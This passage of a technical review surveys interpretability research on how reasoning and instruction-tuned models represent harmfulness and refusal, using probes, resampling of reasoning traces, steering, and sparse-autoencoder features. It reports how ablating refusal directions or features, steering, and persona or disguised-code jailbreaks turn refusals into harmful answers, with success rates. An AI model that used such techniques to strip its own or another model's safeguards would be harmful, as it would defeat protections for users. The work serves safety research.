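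The evidence that something relevant happens at the template is stronger. When Yin and colleagues cut traces short by inserting the end-of-thinking marker early, forcing the model to answer, the cliff shrank and the model refused more often. The template's words are the same in every run, so the size of the cliff must depend on information that attention brings in from the earlier text.

They therefore looked at individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention component. For each head, they kept its output at the cliff, set the other heads in the layer to zero, and passed the resulting update to the probe. A small share of heads pushed the score down strongly, and removing 3% of heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. Attention also opposed refusal late in Sarvam-30B, so the finding is not isolated. However, the rate counts only harmful outputs, so incoherent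 text would count as safe. To keep the text coherent, the researchers rescaled activations and avoided removing 10% of heads during generation, but some of the improvement may still not be proper refusals.

They also used the size of the cliff, meaning the drop from the plateau score to the final score, to choose training data. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000, lowered its rate of harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 32.0% to 5.0%. Fine-tuning on the full set lowered it to 2.5%. The published comparison doesn't include 700 randomly chosen examples, so the benefit might come from safety training on almost any small set.

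### Regenerating the rest of the trace

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, measured outcomes instead of activations. They gave 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts to four open reasoning models. Each model wrote five reasoning traces per prompt and five answers per trace. One of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, then scored every answer, including its own, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance, without access to the trace.

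If the trace made no difference, answers that share a trace should vary about as much as answers that don't. Let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of all the scores for prompt $i$, and $\sigma_{ij}$ the standard deviation among answers that follow trace $j$. If every answer after one trace scores 0 and every answer after a second trace scores 1, $\sigma_i$ is 0.5 and both values of $\sigma_{ij}$ are zero. The averages across prompts were:

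| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers that share a trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the reasoning trace nearly eliminated the variation in GPT-OSS-20B's answers. About half of the variation remained in the two DeepSeek models, so the same reasoning could still lead to different answers.

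These averages somewhat exaggerate the effect, because dividing scores into small groups lowers the average spread even when the grouping is arbitrary. If one answer in 25 complies fully and the rest are refusals, the overall standard deviation is 0.196, but the average within five groups of five is only 0.08. Individual prompts provide more convincing evidence. For one prompt, all ten answers generated after two of the traces complied, while all fifteen generated after the other three were refusals. If each answer had independently had a 40% chance of complying, five unanimous groups of five would occur about five times in a million.

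Yamaguchi and colleagues cut the trace after each sentence to find where the outcome is determined. At each cut, they had the model continue from the prompt and the sentences so far, writing the rest of the trace and the answer ten times, and scored the results. They used 32 prompts for each of two models, choosing prompts for which the trace clearly determined the outcome. Their findings therefore don't cover prompts that the model always refuses, where the outcome may be settled before any reasoning.

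In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation dropped sharply near the start of the trace, often after the first sentence. Two openings with almost the same meaning could lead to very different results. In one case, 15 continuations from each gave average scores of 0.00 and 0.98. The same two openings gave scores of 0.13 and 1.00 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both models had learned from the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers suggest that they inherited an association between certain openings and certain outcomes. Some openings were less decisive and left the average near 0.5.

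In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation declined gradually over the whole trace. Its developer had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about safety policies, whereas the DeepSeek models had only learned to imitate another model's traces. Models trained by imitation might reproduce the form of deliberation but little of its function. The models also differ in size and architecture, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

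### Why the two methods can name different moments

Let $q_t$ be the probability that the model will refuse, given the prompt and the first $t$ tokens it has written. Resampling estimates $q_t$ by counting refusals among the continuations. Since the model draws its next token $x$ from its own probabilities,

$$q_t = \sum_x p(x \mid \text{text so far}) \; q_{t+1}(x).$$

The current outcome probability, $q_t$, is the average of its possible values after the next token. If the next token is certain, there is only one possible value, so $q_{t+1}$ equals $q_t$. The outcome probability can therefore change only at tokens that could have been different.

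A probe score has no such restriction, because each token has its own activation and the probe may respond differently to each one. The closing template is almost the same in every trace, so once the model has begun writing it, the probability of refusal can hardly change, even if the probe score falls steeply. The earlier choice to stop reasoning at that point can change the probability, which fits the finding that cutting the trace short produced more refusals.

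For example, suppose that after the first sentence nine out of ten continuations comply. The trace goes on to mention risks, the probe's score is 0.8 until the template lowers it to 0.1, and the model complies. Resampling shows that the text made compliance likely at the first sentence, but this probe does not detect the coming answer until the template.

Yin et al. and Yamaguchi et al. both studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and their results differ in this way. They used different prompts, so measuring how often the probe lags behind the outcome would require applying both methods to the same traces.

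In resampling, every continuation starts from the same activations as the original run, so the results reflect however the model uses them, including any information a linear probe couldn't read. However, resampling takes a lot of compute and its results are imprecise. Ten refusals out of ten are compatible with a true compliance rate of up to about 26%, and resampling after each sentence can't show which word within the sentence mattered.

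### Steering with the trace fixed, absent or regenerated

If the text of the reasoning trace helps determine the answer, changing only the activations should work less well in a reasoning model. Yamaguchi and colleagues found some evidence of this. Ablating a refusal direction made all four models they tested comply more often, but it worked less reliably than in the models Arditi and colleagues tested. It also typically cut scores on ordinary reasoning benchmarks by 5–30%.

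In *Beyond a Single Direction* (May 2026), Yang, Meier and colleagues separated the two influences in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They computed refusal directions from 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones, using either the final template token after the request or the final one after the trace. They then steered the model away from refusal on 100 other harmful requests that it had refused without steering.

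| Steering | Chain of thought | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Direction from the end of the request | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Direction from the end of the trace | Original, kept fixed | 43% |
| Direction from the end of the request | Absent | 70% |
| Direction from the end of the request | Regenerated during steering | 94% |
| None | Reused from the steered run | 48% |

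Steering reversed fewer than half of the refusals when the original trace was kept. When the model wrote a new trace under steering, it complied almost every time. Even with the steering then switched off, the new trace led to compliance in 48% of cases. Yang and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on both the text and the activations.

The reasoning trace affects the answer only through activations, so the text and the activations are not separate channels in the model. They differ in practice because words persist. Steering changes an activation at one layer, but the reasons for refusing remain in the trace, and each new forward pass can compute refusal evidence from them again. If steering also changes those words, that source of evidence disappears.

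The researchers report no result for removing the trace without steering, so the rise from 39% to 70% could come partly from the removal itself rather than from the loss of something that resisted steering. The starting rate of zero is also hard to compare with other work. Yin and colleagues measured 32.0% harmful answers in a distilled model of the same size on JailbreakBench, the source of these 100 requests. The two papers use different methods to judge answers, which may explain the gap. The reported rates are the highest across the layers tested, and the study covers one model. The researchers did not test which sentences in the traces made the difference.

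In an appendix to the study, the researchers compare two ways of identifying refusals. On 50 answers they labelled by hand, a list of stock refusal phrases identified only 36% of the refusals, whereas a safety classifier identified 84%. The refusals in Yin and colleagues' training data all contained such phrases. Their probe may therefore partly detect an upcoming "I'm sorry", and the model could still refuse in other words after a low score at the end of a trace.

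### When every trace opens with "Okay"

Many measures of refusal rely on the first word of the reply. Yang, Yu and colleagues show in *First Token Matters* (September 2026) why this fails at the start of a reasoning trace. They sampled traces from two of the distilled DeepSeek models and found that the vast majority began with "Okay" or "Alright", including traces that ended in a refusal.

They then split responses to harmful requests into those that eventually refused and those that gave a harmful answer, and applied the logit lens at each layer. In both groups, "Okay" and "Alright" rose towards the top of the ranking in the late layers, while words that typically open refusals fell. At layer 32, "Okay" had a probability of 0.55 and "Alright" 0.45, and "I" rounded to 0.00.

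A score such as RES, which compares refusal words with compliant ones, would be strongly negative here for nearly every prompt if "Okay" counts as compliant. A threshold at zero would then predict compliance even when the model goes on to refuse. Small differences among tiny probabilities might still rank the prompts correctly, but this would need testing for each model. The same problem affects attempts to locate a refusal by finding the layer where "sorry" becomes the top-ranked word. For reasoning models, such measures make more sense at the start of the visible answer, where Weng and colleagues took theirs.

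*First Token Matters* also reports an early fall in a refusal signal. The researchers identified attention heads that contribute to refusal in ordinary instruction-tuned models, removed them, and used the resulting change in activations as a refusal direction for each layer. For each token they averaged the projections over all $L$ layers:

$$S_t = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} h_{\ell,t} \cdot v_\ell.$$

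On harmful prompts, the reasoning models and related instruction-tuned models had partly similar scores while processing the request. At the first generated token, the reasoning models' scores dropped sharply. The researchers call this drop onset refusal collapse.

Part of the drop may come from the words themselves. The activation is taken at the generated token, which is usually "Okay" in a reasoning model and often the "I" of "I'm sorry" in the related model. Chang and colleagues found that a token's identity can account for most of the variation in a projection. One of the reasoning models also showed a noticeable drop on harmless prompts, which suggests that the drop is related to starting a reasoning trace as well as to losing a refusal.

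On the distilled models that both papers studied, this fall comes at the beginning of the trace, while the cliff that Yin and colleagues reported comes at the end. One measure uses directions from a different model, averaged over layers, and the other uses a probe trained on the last layer at the end of the trace. The second measure can therefore rise and plateau after the first has collapsed.

The start of the trace affects the outcome. Forcing the model to begin with the word "Safety" lowered harmful answers on the StrongREJECT benchmark from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion one. Adding the refusal direction at the first generated token lowered them to 7.4% and 15.0%. An artificial token trained to do the same job worked when placed after the prompt but not before it. These results are consistent with the resampling study, which also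 found the first sentence important. They show that a different opening can prevent harmful answers, but they don't establish that the natural drop in the projection causes those answers.

### Readings after a harmful answer has begun

Directions measured on the prompt can't show what happens if the model starts to give a harmful answer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) measured separate directions on the tokens of the reply, using instruction-tuned models that wrote no reasoning trace.

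They averaged the residual stream over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of reply: harmful answers, refusals and ordinary helpful answers. Because the models refused the harmful requests, the researchers obtained harmful answers by ablating the prompt's refusal direction. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the average activations for harmful, helpful and refused replies, the directions are

$$v_{\text{harm}} = \frac{a-b}{\lVert a-b \rVert}, \qquad v_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{c-a}{\lVert c-a \rVert}.$$

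They then examined three broad types of successful jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B. At the end of the prompt, jailbreaks that assign the model a persona left harmfulness readable but lowered the refusal signal. Requests that another model had reworded had a lower harmfulness projection than benign prompts, and requests disguised as code resembled benign prompts on both measures. During the reply, the first two types moved close to ordinary harmful answers, so harmfulness became readable even where the prompt had shown little sign of it. Answers to requests disguised as code were also separate from benign answers, but less strongly. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern.

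Chua and colleagues infer that the model recognises harmful content while producing it. The evidence also fits a simpler description, that the activations reflect the harmful text now in the reply. A classifier given only the words might find the same difference. The paper is also inconsistent about requests disguised as code. Its results describe moderate harmfulness during the reply, but its limitations section describes the model as treating these requests as fully benign in both the prompt and the reply.

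The evidence covers less of the reply than the conclusion suggests. The researchers plotted each type of prompt at the reply token where its signal peaked, because the peak comes at different places for different types. These plots can show that harmfulness becomes readable at some point in the answer, but not that it stays readable. The directions come from the first 32 tokens, and a long answer may have thousands.

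A high harmfulness reading during the reply also does not necessarily mean that the reply is harmful. The paper reports positive cosine similarities between the two reply directions, 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen at layer 27. From the definitions, the cosine is positive only if $(c-a)\cdot(a-b) > 0$, so refusals lie further along the harmfulness direction than harmful answers do. If helpful answers averaged 0 on this direction and harmful ones 2, refusals would average more than 2. This is plausible, since a refusal is also a response to a harmful request, but a monitor that flagged high values would flag refusals first. The overlap between the directions also offers another explanation for the strong refusal signal that the researchers found in some harmful answers and described as coming too late, because harmful content would raise both readings.

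A direction found in the prompt also may not work on the reply. In Qwen, the harmfulness directions from the prompt and the reply had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 at layer 12 and 0.31 at layer 27. For the refusal directions, the similarities were 0.10 and 0.30. In Llama, each pair was better aligned at layer 27. If a reading fades after the prompt, the signal may have weakened, or it may now lie along a different direction.

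HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) is a fine-tuning method based on these measurements. It trains the model so that harmful requests activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together, on the prompt, the reply or both. An ablation study compares these options with the same training without the coupling. The measure is the average harmfulness of responses to three jailbreak methods, on a scale from 0 to 1.

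| Coupling | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.400 |
| Prompt only | 0.120 | 0.147 |
| Reply only | 0.113 | 0.217 |
| Both | 0.120 | 0.173 |

Coupling on the reply alone roughly halved the harmfulness score in both models, so training on these late activations can change behaviour. Coupling on both the prompt and the reply did not lower the score further, on average, than coupling on the prompt alone, but both models refused the fewest safe XSTest prompts with this combination.

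## Splitting the signal into finer features

HARC, like most of the methods described so far, uses one direction for harmfulness and one for refusal. Each direction is typically a difference of means, so it contains everything that differed between the two groups. Requests for help with fraud differ from requests for recipes in their topic, in how dangerous a good answer would be, and in the words the model is about to reply with. A projection adds these differences into a single score, so it doesn't show which of them made the score high.

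Suppose a model had four perpendicular directions, one each for weapons, privacy violations, harmful requests in general, and apologies. If harmful prompts about weapons differ from harmless prompts by (3, 0, 2, 2) along these directions, and harmful prompts about privacy differ by (0, 3, 2, 2), the two differences have a cosine similarity of 8/17, or about 0.47. This is within the range of 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues typically found between refusal directions. Two refusal directions can therefore have a similarity this low and still share the components that matter for refusal, which in this example are harmful requests in general and apologies.

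### Dividing an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, with the restriction that only a few may be active at once. For an activation $h$, it computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}} h), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

Here $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, which is zero for most features, and $d_j$ is that feature's direction in the model's activation space. One published autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B-IT represents vectors of 3,584 numbers using about 16,000 features, of which about 91 are active on a typical token.

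Because there are more features than coordinates, an activation can be split in many ways. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) could be 3 units of the first and 4 of the second, or 5 units of the third alone. Training favours using the third alone because that takes fewer features. This doesn't guarantee that the model itself uses the third direction as a single feature.

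The rebuilt activation is a sum, so a difference of means is approximately a sum too, in which each feature's direction counts in proportion to how much its average activation differed between the groups. To ablate a set of features $S$, researchers subtract only their contributions:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j.$$

This leaves everything else in place, including the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to rebuild.

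Researchers, or another language model, give each feature a short label based on the passages of text on which it is most active. These labels may not accurately describe what the feature does in a given prompt. Joad and colleagues found that several features associated with refusal got labels about harm when the examples came from one dataset and labels about the model's limited capabilities when they came from another.

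*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse result from a human check. Three annotators read the labels and top examples for a sample of features and picked the categories of harm that applied, such as privacy violations or misinformation. Their majority choices matched the categories on which the features were actually active only 13.42% of the time. The researchers suspect that the autoencoder was too small to separate the categories cleanly. Most of the features they examined were active on dangerous or sensitive topics, often along with other kinds of harm.

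### Tracing influence between features

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a substitute model in which 30 million sparse features approximate the outputs of the original's MLPs. For each prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns fixed and added error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce.

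They then drew an attribution graph, in which each node is a feature and each link estimates how much one feature raises or lowers another. The full graph is very large, so they removed the nodes and links with little effect on the output and grouped the remaining features by meaning. Because the graph describes the substitute model, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, they suppressed groups of features in Claude and checked whether later features and the reply changed as the graph predicted.

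One of their prompts asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude writes advertisements for either product alone but refuses this one, because mixing the two produces a toxic gas. Its refusals usually begin "I apologize", so the researchers traced the graph back from the word "I". Features for the two chemicals activate features for the danger of mixing them. These activate features for a harmful request, then for declining, and finally features that promote "I". Features for warning the user are also present, but the refusal and the assistant context suppress them.

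*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports three interventions on this circuit:

| Features suppressed | Effect on the reply |
|---|---|
| Danger of mixing bleach and ammonia | Claude writes the advertisement, though it eventually adds a warning |
| Harmful request | Claude writes something closer to a public safety announcement |
| Conversation between a user and an assistant | Claude immediately warns the user instead of refusing |

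The second result is the most informative for measuring harmfulness. With the harmful-request features suppressed, Claude still represented the danger and wrote about it, but it no longer refused at once. So a probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts could be detecting the danger, the classification of the request, or both. However, the researchers held the features at negative multiples of their normal activations, which is a stronger intervention than setting them to zero, and the model may never produce such values by itself.

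### From specific harms to harmful requests

Lindsey and colleagues also estimated connections between features that hold across prompts. They worked back from a general harmful-request feature and found features for particular subjects, such as assassination, criminals and blackmail, which were mostly active on ordinary text like that used in pretraining. The general features were mostly active in conversations where a user asks an assistant for something harmful or inappropriate. Working forwards, they found refusal features deeper in the model.

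Researchers built attribution graphs for 200 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench. Several dozen features consistently influenced Claude's refusals, and these fell loosely into several groups by meaning. The researchers take this as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

They propose that pretraining produces many separate features for kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning then connects these to general harmful-request features, which trigger refusals. As evidence, they report finding very few refusal features when they trained the feature dictionary only on pretraining text. But a dictionary can learn only features that are active in its training data, so if refusal features are rarely active outside conversations, this one would miss them regardless of when they formed. Applying the same dictionary to the model before and after fine-tuning would be a better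 test.

The proposal fits Llorente-Saguer's finding that harmfulness is readable in base models. A probe can add up a base model's features for weapons, fraud, blackmail and so on, so the model would not need a general harmful-request feature. In that case, the probe's single score would be a summary the researcher created, with no counterpart in the model.

Another case in the same paper shows that a model can represent the parts of a dangerous request before it represents the whole. Claude began a harmful answer and refused only after its first sentence. Early in the reply, features for a dangerous object and for a request for instructions were active, but features for making that object were not. The two most relevant harmful-request features reached only about 30% and 10% of their activation on a direct version of the request. After Claude had written the action and the object together,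 the features for making the object rose to about 80% of their activation on the direct version.

Turning on one of these combined features at the earlier point, at ten times its later strength, activated harmful-request features and could make Claude refuse immediately. Features for the object alone raised the probability of refusal to at most 6%. A probe sensitive to dangerous objects would have flagged the reply before Claude had combined the object with the request.

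Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small part of the mechanism. The graphs treat attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. They also don't show why a feature stayed inactive when it might have been expected to activate.

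### A feature that redirects attention

A later Anthropic experiment, reported in *Circuits Updates* (2025), addressed the gap in attention. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work in this collection like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question followed a statement that the user intended harm.

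Claude still appeared to represent which answer was correct. A feature for correct answers was more active on the correct option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. The change was in the attention heads that normally carry the correct option forward. An attention head scores an earlier token by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from the earlier one. Features for harm contributed to the keys, and a feature the researchers call "refuse and redirect" contributed to the queries. Together they lowered the attention score by 3.4 standard deviations relative to random pairs of features. The two options then received similar attention, with the wrong one often receiving slightly more.

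Steering against this one feature restored accuracy to 93%, and steering against it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct answer did not reliably help, but amplifying it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that harm detection may be spread over more features and layers than the response to harm.

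An accuracy of 48.1% is close to chance, so the result does not show Claude consistently picking the false answer. It fits a disruption in how Claude chooses answers better than it fits deliberate deception. The feature is normally active when Claude declines a harmful request and offers an alternative, but these replies contain no refusals, so a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would find nothing.

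### Searching for features that cause refusal

Prakash and colleagues looked for sets of features whose removal turns a refusal into a harmful answer, using 861 harmful prompts with Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each prompt, they collected the features whose directions were closest to the refusal direction and ablated more and more of them until the model complied. They then tested these features in random blocks of five and discarded those that barely changed the probability of "I", which tends to start a refusal.

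This left 110 distinct features across all prompts for Llama and 2,538 for Gemma. Ablating each prompt's set of features led Llama to give harmful answers to 70% of the prompts and Gemma to 33%. Ablating the same number of random active features led to no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma, so the selected features matter. Most of their labels concerned programming or punctuation and only some concerned harm or violence, so their importance could not have been predicted from the labels.

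Many of the chosen features were inactive on the prompts for which the search had selected them, including 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma. Leaving these features out of the ablation reduced successes to 372 prompts in Llama (43%) and 103 in Gemma (12%), even though removing a feature that is already at zero should do nothing. The researchers conclude that ablating the active features causes dormant ones to switch on and take over, a redundancy known as the hydra effect.

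The dormant features are harder to interpret because of where they switch on. In Llama, 74% became active on fixed system tokens, and about 97% of those did so on the token that marks the start of the text. That token comes before the request, so its activation can't depend on what the user asked. Features that switch on there are responding to the ablation itself and can't be a second detector of harm. They may still influence refusal. When the researchers forced such features on in Gemma, the model described meditation as potentially harmful at lower strengths and refused to discuss it at higher ones. The same intervention in Llama mostly produced garbled text containing "no".

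To find more features, the researchers trained a factorization machine, a classifier that can respond to pairs of features as well as to single ones:

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} (v_i \cdot v_j)\, x_i x_j.$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and the learned vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$ determine how much a pair of features contributes beyond their separate effects. Ablating additional features chosen this way brought success back up to 57% in Llama and 31% in Gemma. Ablating the features with the largest weights in a linear probe gave only 101 successes in Llama. The researchers infer that refusal features interact nonlinearly. However, the comparison was uneven, because they chose the factorization machine's features for their similarity to features already known to affect refusal and didn't do the same for the probe.

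### Refusing for different reasons

Models also refuse when they lack the knowledge to answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared these refusals with safety refusals using 213 matched sets of four prompts. In one set, a prompt might ask for a fictional person's phone number, which the model can't know, and another for a real person's private number. The other two prompts keep the same wording but ask for something the model can answer safely. The study tested three instruction-tuned models and a version of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal.

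For each kind, they took the difference between the mean activations on refused and answerable prompts at the last prompt token. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. This is higher than most of the similarities Joad and colleagues found, perhaps because matched prompts remove many differences in topic.

Son and colleagues then measured how much of each direction lies along the line midway between them. They report a shared length of 0.92 to 0.95 and a remainder of 0.32 to 0.39 as evidence that the shared part dominates. These numbers add nothing to the cosine similarity $c$, because the shared length is $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ and the remainder is $\sqrt{(1-c)/2}$. Even two perpendicular directions would have a shared length of 0.71.

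In the transfer test, a probe trained on safety refusals classified the knowledge prompts with 80–86% accuracy, while a probe trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58–63% on the safety prompts. The researchers infer that the safety direction captures more of what the two kinds of refusal have in common. Part of the gap may come from thresholds that don't suit the new prompts. AUROC would have ruled this out because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

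The paper describes refusal as a process in which the model first commits to refusing and then, in its last layers, specifies the reason. Logit-lens results at the final layer give this some support, since the shared direction promotes words such as "sorry", while the difference between the directions separates words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". But like other logit-lens results, these may reveal only the point at which the wording becomes decodable. The transfer gap was already present in early layers, which suggests that information about the reason is available well before the last layers.

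In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) separated two other kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B-IT. One set of prompts asked for harmful content, and the other asked the model to reveal its system prompt or safety rules. At layer 20, the directions separating each set from neutral questions were about 75 degrees apart. Both directions come from the same token, so a difference in pooling can't explain the angle. Noise could explain it, because they had only ten prompts per category to fit vectors of 3,584 numbers. Two methods of finding the harmful-content direction from the same prompts produced directions 47 degrees apart.

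Their ablations are stronger evidence that the two kinds differ. Removing the 250 features most associated with harmful content reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 55%, while refusals of questions about the model stayed at 100%. Removing the 250 features most associated with questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions to 35%, while refusals of harmful prompts only fell to 95%. Each category had only 20 prompts, so a single prompt shifts the rate by five percentage points, but the drops are large. However, many of the lost refusals to questions about the model became evasive replies, and the model disclosed little more than before.

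The harmful-content direction also affects how the model refuses. Adding it to prompts about the model itself raised the rate of safety-related wording from 2.55 to 10.37 matches per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for random directions. The model still refused, but it cited harm or illegality instead of describing itself as a language model. The count includes phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the rise reflects more formulaic refusals. Adding the other direction to harmful prompts had a much smaller effect on wording.

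### One direction or many features

Steering makes refusal look simpler than it is, because different directions can have the same effect on it. Suppose later layers compute the evidence for refusal as $w \cdot x$, where $x$ is the activation and $w$ is a fixed vector of length 1. Adding a direction $r$ with strength $\alpha$ changes the evidence by $\alpha\,(w \cdot r)$. Two directions of length 1 that lie 45 degrees either side of $w$ are perpendicular to each other, but both add $0.71\alpha$ to the evidence, so they would raise the refusal rate equally.

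Another problem with the steering results from Joad and colleagues is that most are close to the maximum. At the reported strength, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of benign ones, which leaves little room for any difference to appear. The direction for incomplete questions was weaker in the other two models, making Llama refuse 65% of harmful prompts and Qwen 50%.

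Sparse autoencoder features help explain the similarity. For each type of refusal, the researchers ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. The types shared a small core of features, but many other features were specific to one or a few types, such as those for saying "I don't understand" or for legal disclaimers. Steering with the average direction of just ten features per type raised refusals of both harmful and benign prompts, while random features had much weaker effects.

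Ablation separates the types more clearly. The researchers removed each direction in turn and counted how many harmful prompts the model stopped refusing. In Gemma, no single-type direction reversed more than 14.1% of refusals, and most reversed under 5%. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 types reversed 81.1% in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen, more than any single-type direction did in the same model.

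The example at the start of this section shows how this could happen. Removing the weapons direction, (3, 0, 2, 2), from the privacy activation, (0, 3, 2, 2), shrinks the last two numbers from 2 to about 1.06, so 53% of the shared signal remains. If there were 11 types built the same way, each with its own topic direction, averaging their activations would shrink the topic numbers but leave the shared numbers at 2. Removing that average from any of the 11 activations would then reduce its shared numbers to zero. Real features are not perpendicular and their proportions vary, but the example reproduces the observed pattern, in which single-type directions steer well but transfer poorly under ablation, while a mixed direction steers and transfers well.

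It may also explain why Arditi and colleagues found one direction so effective. Their harmful instructions came from several datasets, so their direction was already an average over many kinds of harm. Their result is compatible with the finer decompositions if many features identify particular harms and reasons, and most of those features contribute to a smaller shared signal that affects whether the model refuses. One well-chosen direction may be enough to predict or change the refusal rate, but it can't show whether a request scored highly because of its topic, its danger or the model's upcoming refusal.

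Under the many-feature account, the number of features is still unknown. Prakash and colleagues found 23 times as many in Gemma as in the larger Llama, but they used different autoencoders for the two models. They also cite evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. A feature that appears in one decomposition but not another may therefore reflect the autoencoder more than the model.

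## Measuring how strong a safety signal is

Researchers often describe a harmfulness or refusal signal as strong, weak, growing or suppressed, but these descriptions depend on the unit of measurement. A projection of 10 may be extreme at one layer and ordinary at another, and a signal that grows in one unit can shrink in another. A prompt can also have a strong signal at a layer where the distributions for harmful and harmless prompts overlap heavily.

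### Seven measures

Let $h$ be a prompt's activation at one layer and token, and $u$ a direction of length 1. Let $\mu$ be the average length (norm) of the activations at that layer. The projections of harmless prompts onto $u$ have mean $m_0$ and standard deviation $s_0$, and those of harmful prompts have mean $m_1$. The pooled standard deviation $s$ is the square root of the average of the two groups' variances.

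| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw projection | $p = h \cdot u$ | How far does the activation extend along the direction? |
| Cosine similarity | $p / \lVert h \rVert$ | How closely does the activation point along the direction? |
| Norm-divided projection | $p / \mu$ | How large is the projection next to a typical activation at this layer? |
| Standardised distance | $(p - m_0)/s_0$ | How unusual would this projection be for a harmless prompt? |
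| Cohen's $d$ | $(m_1 - m_0)/s$ | How far apart are the two groups, relative to their spread? |
| Probe log-odds | $w \cdot h + b$ | How strongly does a trained probe favour "harmful"? |
| Sparse feature activation | $z_j$ | How active is one learned feature? |

Cohen's $d$ is the only one of the seven measures that describes two groups rather than a single prompt. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, $d$ determines the AUROC, which is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A $d$ of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76, and a $d$ of 2 gives 0.92.

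The first three measures have no natural zero. All chat prompts share some content, such as the template, so even harmless prompts may project well above or below zero. Subtracting the mean for harmless prompts corrects for this.

Probe log-odds depend on how the researcher trained the probe. A heavier penalty on large weights shrinks the log-odds, often with little effect on how the probe ranks prompts. The log-odds also depend on the mix of training prompts. For example, a probe trained on prompts that were half harmful might give a new prompt log-odds of 8, or odds of about 3,000 to 1. If only one real prompt in 1,000 is harmful, subtracting about 6.9 from the log-odds corrects for the difference and leaves odds of about 3 to 1.

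Sparse feature activations have arbitrary units too. The autoencoder multiplies $z_j$ by the feature's direction $d_j$, so doubling the length of $d_j$ and halving $z_j$ leaves the product unchanged. It is fairer to compare a feature's activation with its activation on another prompt. Lindsey and colleagues did this when they expressed the activations of harmful-request features as percentages of their values on a direct version of the request. Standardised distance often fails for sparse features, because a feature may be zero on every harmless prompt in the sample, which makes $s_0$ zero.

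### One prompt at two layers

Suppose a harmful prompt has these values, and the harmless mean is zero at both layers:

| | Layer 10 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation norm | 20 | 100 |
| Raw projection | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless standard deviation | 1 | 5 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Standardised distance | 4 | 2 |

The raw projection grows 2.5 times, but the cosine similarity and the standardised distance both halve. The cosine similarity falls because the rest of the activation grows faster than the projection, and the standardised distance falls because the ordinary variation among harmless prompts does too.

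Dividing by the norm and dividing by the spread can lead to different conclusions about how strong a signal is. If the harmless standard deviation at layer 30 were 1 instead of 5, the cosine would still be 0.1, but the prompt would be 10 standard deviations from the harmless mean.

Neither correction shows how well a layer separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose harmful prompts average 1 at layer 10 and 10 at layer 30, with the same spread as the harmless prompts at each layer. Cohen's $d$ is then 1 at layer 10 and 2 at layer 30, and the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.92. Layer 30 is the better place for a detector, even though this prompt stands out more at layer 10.

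### Why activations get longer with depth

Each layer adds an update $f$ to the residual stream $r$, and the squared norm becomes

$$\lVert r + f \rVert^2 = \lVert r \rVert^2 + 2\, r \cdot f + \lVert f \rVert^2.$$

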